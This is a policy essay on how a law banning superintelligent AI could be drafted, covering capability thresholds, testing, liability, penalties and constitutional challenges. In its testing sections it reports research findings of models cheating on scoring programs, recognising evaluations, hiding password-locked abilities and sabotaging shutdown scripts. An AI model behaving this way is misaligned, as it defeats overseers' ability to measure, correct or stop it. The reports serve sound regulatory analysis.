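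*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect slower erosion at small scale. The researchers retrained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and found that these inventions accounted for only a small part of the supposed gain. Much of the rest came from methods that help large models more than small ones. If that holds for dangerous capabilities, a group with $64,000 will have to wait longer than the simple formula implies.

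Figures from 2026 point the other way, though less clearly than they first appear to. OpenAI has published the prediction error of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. But the error also falls when a company spends more on computation, so the faster fall is not an estimate of efficiency gains. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up its training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI similarly attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For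 Common AI Safety Limits*.

A drafter should probably plan for a gain of at least threefold a year and not rely on any particular figure.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability test measures danger much more directly than a compute threshold does. A model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen is dangerous however much compute went into training it. But developers can only run the test after training, or at best partway through. A ban based on tests can therefore sensibly forbid a developer to keep training, use or release a model that fails, though it is much harder to justify punishing the developer for having created it.

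Test results also depend on method. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In 2026 METR gave three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model sometimes cheated. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours under a third way of scoring it. METR did not consider these figures robust.

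Suppose a law banned models that could do 40 hours of human work unaided. GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal under the strictest scoring and illegal under the other two. A company would argue, correctly, that a model that tricks the scoring program hasn't done the work. A regulator could reply, also correctly, that finding a flaw in the program is itself a worrying skill. The legislature has to choose a scoring rule in advance or give someone the power to choose it.

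Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since reported in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve on tasks where a computer could check the answer, but METR's staff found that none of the evaluations that models designed for them were useful.

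AI models can do much better on tests than in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with records from inside two companies. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, Google's models can complete real research tasks about nine minutes long and OpenAI's can complete tasks of 16 minutes. The forecasts were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The 16-minute figure includes his adjustment for vague instructions and faulty tools, and METR's times come from generally skilled people, who can take up to ten times as long as a specialist. Much of the gap remains after accounting for these factors. But benchmarks don't necessarily exaggerate danger, because an attacker can choose the tidy, checkable tasks that models do best.

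Models can also tell when someone is testing them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. A model that recognises a test need not behave differently in it, but one trained to be useful and to avoid being shut down would have some reason to. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this awareness to grow.

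Testers can check for a hidden ability by briefly training the model on the dangerous task. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues built models that showed an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the ability back without it. A law that relies on tests should therefore give testers the right to fine-tune the model, which they can't do through an ordinary customer account.

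### False alarms and misses

Someone has to choose a cutoff score, however good the test is. In a hypothetical example, developers submit 100 models a year, ten of which are truly dangerous, and a regulator blocks any model that scores above the cutoff.

| Line | Dangerous models blocked | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 40 points | 9 | 1 | 27 |

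Lowering the line from 60 to 40 stops three additional dangerous models and blocks 22 additional harmless ones. That is worthwhile if the legislature thinks missing one dangerous model is more than about seven times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Most people would accept blocking far more than seven harmless models to stop one that could start a pandemic. But three-quarters of the models blocked at 40 points would be harmless, so a score above the line would be poor evidence that any particular model is dangerous.

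If a third of the dangerous models recognised the test and hid their ability completely, the lower line would stop six dangerous models instead of nine, and would still block 27 harmless ones. Changing the passing score would not fix that, so the regulator needs a better test.

### Testing for warning signs

The precursor characteristics in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act are capabilities too, and some are easier to test than others.

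Uplift for weapons is fairly well defined. Researchers can give one group of beginners the model and another group only the internet, then compare how many complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure. But small differences require large trials. Reliably detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 8% would take about 1,000 people in each group, and the developer might release two more models before the trial was finished.

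Resistance to shutdown is easy to test, but the result can depend on a single sentence in the instructions. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. When the instructions told the model to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the shutdown program in seven of 100 runs. Without that sentence, it did so in 79 of 100. A statute would have to specify which instructions the test should use and whether seven failures in 100 are too many.

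Recursive self-improvement is the hardest to define. OpenAI, in a report on its own research, defines it as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". If a legislature copied that definition into a ban, every laboratory whose engineers use a coding assistant would already be breaking the law. The sponsors of the American bill are worried about a stronger form, in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next.

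Suppose a company needs six months to produce a new generation of its model. With ordinary automation, better tools might cut that to three months, where it would stay. With recursive improvement, each generation would halve the time again:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months.

An inspector who had seen only the first two intervals, of six months and three months, could not tell which process was under way. The third interval would show which it was, but by then 10.5 of the 12 months would have passed. In reality, chip shortages or the time that experiments take would slow the sequence, perhaps a great deal, but the clearest evidence would still arrive late.

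The developers' own figures show substantial automation with people still in charge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The type of work made a big difference, with agents succeeding in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own work, and the company calls the picture partial.

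The best outside evidence on Anthropic is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

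A legislature might draw the line where AI doubles the pace of research. METR's interval includes 2, so the evidence wouldn't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Even with the central estimates, the answer would depend on which paces were compared. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would have multiplied that pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, which is under the line. A prosecutor who compared this year's pace with last year's would say the company had reached the line.

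Regulating things that leave records would be more practical. A law could forbid an AI system to start a large training run, or to change the design of its successor, unless a named person had reviewed the plan. Logs would record who approved what and when, but not whether the reviewer understood it. That is a serious weakness at current volumes. The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use each use at least $23,000 worth a day at list prices, which produces more than anyone could read. A regulator could at least limit the size of the run that one person may approve.

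U.S. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, want to collect this kind of evidence before anyone sets a line. Their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track automated AI research, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office. Federal testers could request developers' internal figures, including estimates of work completed without human review. The bill would not ban anything, and the power to request figures appears to apply only to companies with government testing agreements.

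### OpenAI's proposed limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of line in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and Brockman call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The company's reason, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), is that even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues the goals its makers intended, could end up beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. To pass the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models.

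OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it a week earlier. A model gives each possible next token a probability, p. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the tokens that actually come next:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p,

where T is the number of tokens. A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation set, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. At about 0.76, or 47%, a model began producing what Pachocki considers groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the model would give the right token about an even chance, but he doesn't know what they will be.

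As a legal line, this has advantages over compute. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with a twenty-seventh of the operations, its score will be the same, so the line doesn't erode in the same way. The developer can watch the score fall during training and stop, and can also forecast the result. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted the model's final error on the company's own code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

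The biggest weakness is that perplexity ignores most of what happens after the main training run. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score about the same. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, mostly because of later training and reasoning at the time of use. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have permitted all of that progress. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself acknowledges this problem, and also that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that floor, a tiny improvement in the score could mean a large gain in ability.

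Comparing scores between companies is a more manageable problem. Developers divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests measuring error per byte of text instead. Microsoft has reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. This score is comparable with OpenAI's because both companies used the same tokens and test set.

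Companies now want low scores, which indicate a more capable model, but under a legal limit a company near the line would want a higher one. OpenAI's test set comes from its own code, so a developer could make its model look less capable than it is by leaving similar code out of the training data. A model trained only on genetic sequences would predict OpenAI's code very badly but might still be able to design viruses. Regulators would therefore need several secret test sets on different subjects.

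Perplexity also does not measure intelligence "relative to people". Shlegeris and colleagues, in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small models of the time. A limit set at human performance on this task would have banned GPT-3. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, and any comparison with people would have to come from those.

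The proposal is still an outline, and a legislature couldn't enact it yet. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki named no first limit and no date. He also didn't specify the safety milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). But OpenAI gave up something by publishing its scores, which competitors can use, and that makes the proposal more credible than a promise alone.

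### Combining measures and updating the line

The EU's AI Act already combines a compute threshold with judgement, but it uses them to impose duties rather than a ban. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its capabilities.

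A ban could follow the same order. Before starting a training run above a fairly low compute line, a developer would file its plans and a forecast of the model's performance. Independent testers would examine the model at set points during training and again before the developer used it internally. The prohibition would depend on the test results, so crossing the compute line would not itself be an offence. The developer would know in advance that it had to submit to testing, and it would learn whether it had to stop before spending its whole budget.

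Each added stage reduces false alarms but may also miss a dangerous model. In the invented example, the regulator could give a second, independent test to the 36 models above 40 points. If that test caught 90% of the dangerous models and cleared 70% of the harmless ones, about eight of each would remain blocked. That is better than the 60-point line, which stopped only six dangerous models. But if the initial compute line had let through a small model that can design viruses, no later test would find it. A drafter should therefore add a lower compute line for biological models, as Biden's order did, and a power to call in any model for testing.

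Someone then has to keep the compute line current. California's Department of Technology is to recommend changes each year from 2027, but only the legislature can enact them. The European Commission can change its threshold itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. A formula in the statute would be faster still, but it would write a guess about efficiency gains into law. After three years, a line that fell sixfold a year would be one-eighth as high as one that fell threefold a year. The faster-falling line would also be below 10^23, the level that the Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so it would cover many ordinary developers.

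An agency with its own testers could do better by looking each year for the model that has the dangerous capability and was trained with the least compute. If that model took 10^25 operations, the agency could set the line at about 1.7 × 10^24, which leaves room for a sixfold gain in training efficiency before the next review. It should also be able to lower the line between reviews if a method that needs less compute appears. A new line should apply only to training that starts after the agency announces it, since developers can't comply with a limit that didn't exist when they made their plans. The agency would also need a legal right to developers' records, because under a voluntary arrangement a company can withhold the evidence that matters most, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report.

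## Who is liable, with what penalties, and how a ban is lifted

After defining what is banned, a drafter has to decide whom to punish for violations, what prosecutors must prove about the defendant's state of mind, how heavy the penalty should be, and what must happen before the ban can end. The choice of defendant and the chance of getting caught probably matter more than the length of the prison term, although press coverage of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) has concentrated on its 20-year terms.

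### Who is liable

Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, but S. 5493 would mostly punish those in charge. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms would apply to "certain company decisionmakers" and to unaffiliated individuals, presumably people working outside any company. A salaried engineer who followed instructions seems to fit neither description. However, general federal law treats anyone who intentionally helps commit a federal crime as guilty of it, so an engineer who kept working on a project they knew was illegal could still go to prison.

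The same rule would apply to a cloud company whose managers knew what a customer was training, but rarely to one that rented out chips without asking how they would be used. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the US Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack merely because the terrorist group had used their services like everyone else. A drafter who wants cloud companies to check their customers should therefore impose a separate duty to do so, with its own penalty.

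"Decisionmaker" is an awkward term because executives can arrange for no single person to have made the decision. American food and drug law avoids this problem by holding executives liable if they had the authority to prevent a violation. On that basis, the Supreme Court in 1975 upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning. But Park's fine was $250, and judges would be much less willing to apply that rule to a crime with a 20-year sentence. It would be fairer to require one named officer to sign a statement before each large training run. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has a similar requirement for company accounts, and an executive who wilfully certifies false ones faces up to 20 years in prison.

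S. 2938, the compulsory testing bill, covers a wider group. It applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for interstate or foreign commerce, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). "Owns" would cover a company that bought a finished model, but probably not its shareholders, who normally risk only the money they invested. Most users would not be liable under either bill. S. 5493 would forbid acquiring a superintelligent system, including by downloading it, but a customer who types questions into someone else's system does not acquire it in any ordinary sense.

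### What prosecutors must prove

American lawyers usually choose among four standards. Under strict liability, the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant. Negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Recklessness means noticing a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignoring it. Knowledge means being aware of the relevant fact or practically certain of it. The table applies these standards to the company with the virus-designing model, assuming a law that bans releasing any such model.

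| What the company did | Strict liability | Negligence | Recklessness | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested carefully but missed the ability | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Never tested | Liable | Liable | Only if it recognised the risk | Rarely |
| Released despite testers' warnings of a serious risk | Liable | Liable | Liable | Probably not |
| Released after tests confirmed the ability | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |

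The recklessness standard for prison terms in S. 5493 protects people who break the law by accident, but it also rewards executives who avoid finding out whether they are breaking it. American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the person believed the fact was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it. A simpler approach would be to make failure to test an offence in itself.

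Prosecutors would have plenty of quotations to cite as evidence of recklessness. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects several, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". But that estimate was about AI in general. A jury would have to decide whether the defendant recognised that one particular system might cross the legal threshold, and a memo from the company's own testers would be far better evidence of that than an interview.

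A sensible combination would hold the company strictly liable, requiring it to stop and pay, but imprison a person only if they were at least reckless. The EU's AI Act has no prison terms, but it also varies its treatment of fault. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model only for an intentional or negligent breach. For banned practices, the Act mentions intention and negligence only as factors in setting the amount of the fine. However, the EU's highest court has held that fines under the bloc's data protection law, which has a similar clause, require fault.

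The burden of proof can decide a case when the science is uncertain. If the evidence shows a 70% chance that a model exceeds the legal limit, the state should win a civil case, where it has to show only that its claim is more likely than not, but lose a criminal case, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 splits the burden. Once prosecutors show that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In an AI case, prosecutors could prove that a company released a model above the compute line, and the company would then have to prove that the model had passed the required tests. That seems fair, since the company holds the records. Texas's 2025 act does the reverse by having courts presume that a defendant used reasonable care.

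### The penalties compared

| Law or bill | Who is punished | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 99, for banned practices | Supplier or deployer | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 101, for general-purpose models | Provider | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (California) | Large developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
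| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Large developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| RAISE Act, original version | Large developer | Up to $10 million, then up to $30 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat | Developer | Up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, then up to 30% |
| Texas act | Developer or deployer | $80,000 to $200,000 per violation that cannot be cured |
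| Crime and Policing Bill (UK), as introduced, for abuse-image generators | Individual | Up to 5 years in prison |
| S. 2938 | Developer | At least $1 million a day |
| S. 5493 | Certain individuals | Up to 20 years in prison, and fines |
| S. 5493 | Company | Dissolution, loss of authorisation to operate, forfeiture of related assets and intellectual property |
| US law on atomic weapons | Anyone | 25 years to life |
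| US law on biological weapons | Anyone | Any term up to life |

Sanders and Casar say the 20-year maximum sentence in their bill, S. 5493, is "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". That is inaccurate for the most obvious offence, because the Atomic Energy Act sets a minimum of 25 years for knowingly taking part in developing an atomic weapon without government authority. The sponsors may have meant another federal crime, helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear programme, which has a 20-year maximum. Their bill is harsher than either nuclear offence in one respect, because a prosecutor would need to prove only recklessness.

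Smallpox is a better comparison than nuclear weapons. Most of the federal law on biological weapons depends on purpose, since it forbids developing an agent "for use as a weapon". But a separate section makes it a crime to knowingly engineer, make or possess the smallpox virus for any purpose without the health secretary's authority, with a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison. Congress banned the virus because of what it can do, and S. 5493 would ban superintelligence for the same reason. The smallpox law is easy to apply because it defines the virus partly by its genetic sequence, which a laboratory can check, but no such test exists for superintelligence.

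### Whether the penalties would deter anyone

Take a developer with revenue of $65 billion a year, about the size of a leading AI company in 2026. Under S. 2938's minimum fine, a violation lasting all year would cost it

$1 million × 365 = $365 million,

or about 0.6% of its revenue. The company would earn each day's fine in about eight minutes. If it had a 30% chance of getting caught, the expected cost would be about $110 million, less than 0.2% of revenue. A court could set a higher fine, since $1 million a day is only the floor, but a company could not count on that in either direction.

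The more useful comparison is with what the company gains. A fine F deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance of detection and G is the profit from breaking the law. If an illegal model would bring in an extra $3 billion and the chance of detection is 30%, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion. At the EU's 3% rate for general-purpose models, the largest possible fine would be $1.95 billion, so the company would come out ahead even if detection were certain. At the 7% rate for banned practices, the maximum would be $4.55 billion, which is enough if the chance of detection exceeds about two in three.

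These sums don't include the loss of customers or, more importantly, the cost of a court order to withdraw the model. Such an order would end the profit from the violation, so it may deter a rich company more than any fine in the table.

S. 2938's flat daily fine would hurt small organisations much more than large ones. Open-source release counts as deployment under the bill, as Legisletter notes, so a nonprofit that published a covered model without joining the testing programme could be bankrupt within a week. It is also unclear when the violation would end, because other people could go on sharing copies for years even if the nonprofit deleted its download page on the first day.

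Executives can pass a fine on to their shareholders, but not a prison sentence. However, a long maximum sentence does not make up for a low chance of detection. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of getting caught deters crime far more than the severity of the punishment. Raising the chance of detection from 30% to 60% would probably deter more violations than raising the sentence from 20 years to 40.

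A different problem with the "corporate death penalty" in S. 5493 is that prosecutors may be afraid to use it. MeriTalk defines the term as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently bars it from doing business. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, of obstructing justice, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. Many lawyers believe the episode made prosecutors more reluctant to charge large companies. A government would be even more reluctant to charge an AI developer that it depended on for cloud services or defence software.

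The sponsors' summary also applies this penalty to violations of "the pauses and prohibitions" alike. On that wording, a company that built superintelligence would face dissolution, and so would the university in the earlier example, which fine-tuned a two-year-old model to summarise medical notes. A judge would no doubt try to avoid dissolving the university. The equal penalty also weakens deterrence where it matters most, because a company that has already broken the pause has little more to lose by going further. A company would have a reason to stop at each stage if fines rose with the size of the training run and dissolution were reserved for knowing attempts to build superintelligence.

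### Why liability after a catastrophe is not enough

Letting victims sue, which some critics of bans prefer, works fairly well for ordinary harms because a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it. It works less well when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, because the company could not pay the rest.

Consider again the model with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of enabling a pandemic that kills a million people. At $13 million a life, the harm would be $13 trillion. If the developer's assets are worth $500 billion, its expected cost from lawsuits is

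0.0001 × $500 billion = $50 million a year,

while the expected harm to everyone else is $1.3 billion a year. The company has a financial reason to spend up to $50 million on preventing the pandemic, even though spending 26 times as much would be worthwhile for society. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem". A developer could make the gap wider by putting its riskiest project in a subsidiary with few assets. And the calculation assumes that the victims' lawyers could trace the virus to the model, which they might well fail to do.

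Compulsory insurance only partly closes the gap. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together would provide roughly $16 billion after an accident. Operators are not liable for damages beyond that amount. The United States relies mainly on licensing and inspection, rather than the threat of lawsuits, to keep reactors safe.

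Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. The company would then pay while it still had money. The break-in at Hugging Face might have been a suitable case. However, a court would need to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, which is about as hard as deciding whether a risk is "material" under SB 53. The method would also not work against a developer whose first serious accident was the catastrophe.

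### Exemptions and whistleblowers

A complete ban would make some safety work illegal. Testers sometimes have to fine-tune a model to find out whether it has hidden abilities, but the pause in S. 5493 would prohibit fine-tuning advanced systems. Unless Congress added an exception, a laboratory could not legally run one of the best tests for the capabilities that the bill forbids.

A general exemption for "safety research" would be too easy to abuse, because every large developer has a safety team and could describe almost any experiment as a test. The smallpox rules are again a better model. The World Health Organization allows only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep the virus, and its experts review their research. A legislature could similarly name a few secure sites, approve each experiment individually, limit its compute, and forbid anyone to remove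 the weights. Inspectors can verify the location of an experiment much more easily than its purpose.

Military AI is a harder case, because governments usually exempt themselves. The ban on atomic weapons exempts the government's own programme, and the EU's AI Act excludes military systems. Such an exemption makes some sense if the fear is that terrorists will misuse a model. But if nobody can control superintelligence, an army could lose control of it as easily as a company could, and rival governments would assume that each other's armies were building it. A drafter who accepts the sponsors' argument for a permanent ban therefore has no good reason to exempt the armed forces.

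Governments would learn of many violations from employees. SB 53 protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If a worker shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the law covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed an illegal training run while maintaining the chips might not qualify, so a ban should protect all employees and contractors.

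Whistleblower protection may not be enough to persuade employees who own shares in their company to report it, since those shares would become worthless if a court dissolved the company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects in larger cases. At 20%, a year of fines under S. 2938 would yield a $73 million reward. A ban should also promise immunity to engineers who come forward early, because staff who fear prison have a strong reason to stay silent.

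### Orders to disable or destroy a system

Punishing a developer does not make its system safe, which is presumably why S. 5493 also provides for disabling and destroying systems.

Regulators have some experience ordering companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. But if Everalbum had secretly kept a copy, it would have violated users' privacy without endangering the public.

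The stages of an order need separate rules because some mistakes are harder to reverse than others. If officials wrongly disconnect a model for a week, the company loses a week's sales. If they wrongly destroy the only copy, the company may lose an asset that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the court loses the evidence. Under federal law on biological weapons, officials normally need a warrant to seize a biological agent, though they can act without one in an emergency. The government must then prove its case at a hearing to keep what it took. A drafter could similarly let the department disconnect an AI system at once, require a hearing within days, and allow destruction only after a judge had ruled. Until then, somebody would have to guard a sealed copy of the weights, which might be the most valuable file in the country to steal. If the judge had good evidence that the system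 was superintelligent, the judge could reasonably order its destruction quickly and accept the loss of evidence.

### How a ban could end

The simplest way to end a ban is to set an expiry date. Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles in 1994 for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because lawmakers did not renew it. An expiry date forces a new debate, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone has solved the safety problem. Developers could buy chips and plan during the ban, then start enormous training runs as soon as it expired.

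The pause in S. 5493 depends instead on the new department having its staff and rules, as Stan reports. The US government did something similar in October 2014, when it stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza and some coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after adopting a new process for reviewing them. Creating that process took three years, even though the field is much smaller than AI. Having a review process also doesn't prove that the research is safe, since it means only that officials will examine each proposal.

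A legislature could require a regulator to find that the technology is safe before lifting the ban. But ministers may overrule or ignore the evidence. The British government stopped fracking in England in November 2019, saying it would need compelling new evidence to change its mind. A new prime minister lifted the moratorium in September 2022 without such evidence, and her successor restored it the next month. For the requirement to work, the statute should give the decision to people whom ministers cannot easily dismiss and let opponents challenge it in court.

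Under Sanders's data-centre bill, Congress would have to pass safeguards before construction could resume. That makes the ban hard to lift by accident, but a developer could wait many years for a divided Congress to act. The permanent ban in S. 5493 would also last until Congress repealed it. Not all of the bill's supporters seem to want a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed it, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

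The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the campaign group Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is closer to that view. Its signatories, tens of thousands of people according to Scher and colleagues, call for a ban on developing superintelligence that would be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Neither condition specifies who would decide whether it had been met.

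Scientific consensus would be very difficult to certify. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Even if the other 62% had all thought the risk negligible, they would not have been a broad consensus. Many leading experts also work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but its job is to summarise research without recommending policy, so it would need a new mandate to certify consensus.

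A statute could use a vote to decide whether the condition for lifting the ban has been met. For example, 90% of a panel with no financial interest in AI might have to agree that the chance of a catastrophe was below a stated figure. People would argue about the 90%, the figure and the choice of members, but the vote would give a clear answer. A harder problem is that scientists usually agree something is safe after studying it, and the ban would prevent them from studying superintelligence. They would have to rely on theory and experiments with weaker systems, which may not behave the same way. This is another reason to allow tightly controlled research, although such research could itself lead to the forbidden system.

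Public buy-in is easier to measure but also easier to manipulate. Changing a few words in a question can change a poll's result. The United States has no national referendum, and Britain needs an act of Parliament to hold one. An election settles dozens of issues at once. The most practical test is probably a recorded vote in the legislature after the scientists have reported, perhaps requiring a larger majority than usual. But a vote in one country would not show that people elsewhere accepted a risk they would share. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt, would put their proposed treaty under a council that starts with the United States and China, so those two governments would in effect decide for everyone, at least at first.

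A later Congress or Parliament can always repeal an ordinary statute, so a new majority could lift the ban without meeting any of the conditions it sets for being lifted. The conditions would still have some effect, because politicians who wanted to ignore them would have to vote publicly for repeal.

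## Constitutional and other legal challenges to a ban

An AI company facing dissolution under S. 5493 would almost certainly challenge the law in court, probably before prosecutors had charged anyone. No American court has ruled on a ban of this kind, so both sides would rely on cases about encryption software, pork, designer drugs and the hydrogen bomb. Free speech is the objection most likely to defeat a ban outright, while most of the others would only force Congress to redraft it.

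### Whether a model counts as speech

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, and the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If the law is content-neutral, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, and the government must show only that the law serves an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. Courts usually apply neither test to a law that regulates pure conduct.

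The main cases on computer code date from around 2000. *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) concerned a mathematician who needed an export licence to publish an encryption program online. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any new ruling, so the opinion is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but called for intermediate scrutiny because code also instructs computers to perform tasks. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted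 what the program did when run.

Model weights are a harder case than source code because nobody can learn a method by reading Ergo's 1.1 trillion numbers, as a programmer can by reading source code. The government would argue that weights are a functional product, published so that others can run them. The company would answer that a chatbot's output is words, that users have a right to receive information, and that developers shape a model's answers much as an editor shapes a magazine.

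Recent rulings tentatively favor the government. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In early 2026 the Third Circuit refused to treat all code as speech and upheld the dismissal of a challenge to New Jersey's restrictions on sharing files for printing guns.

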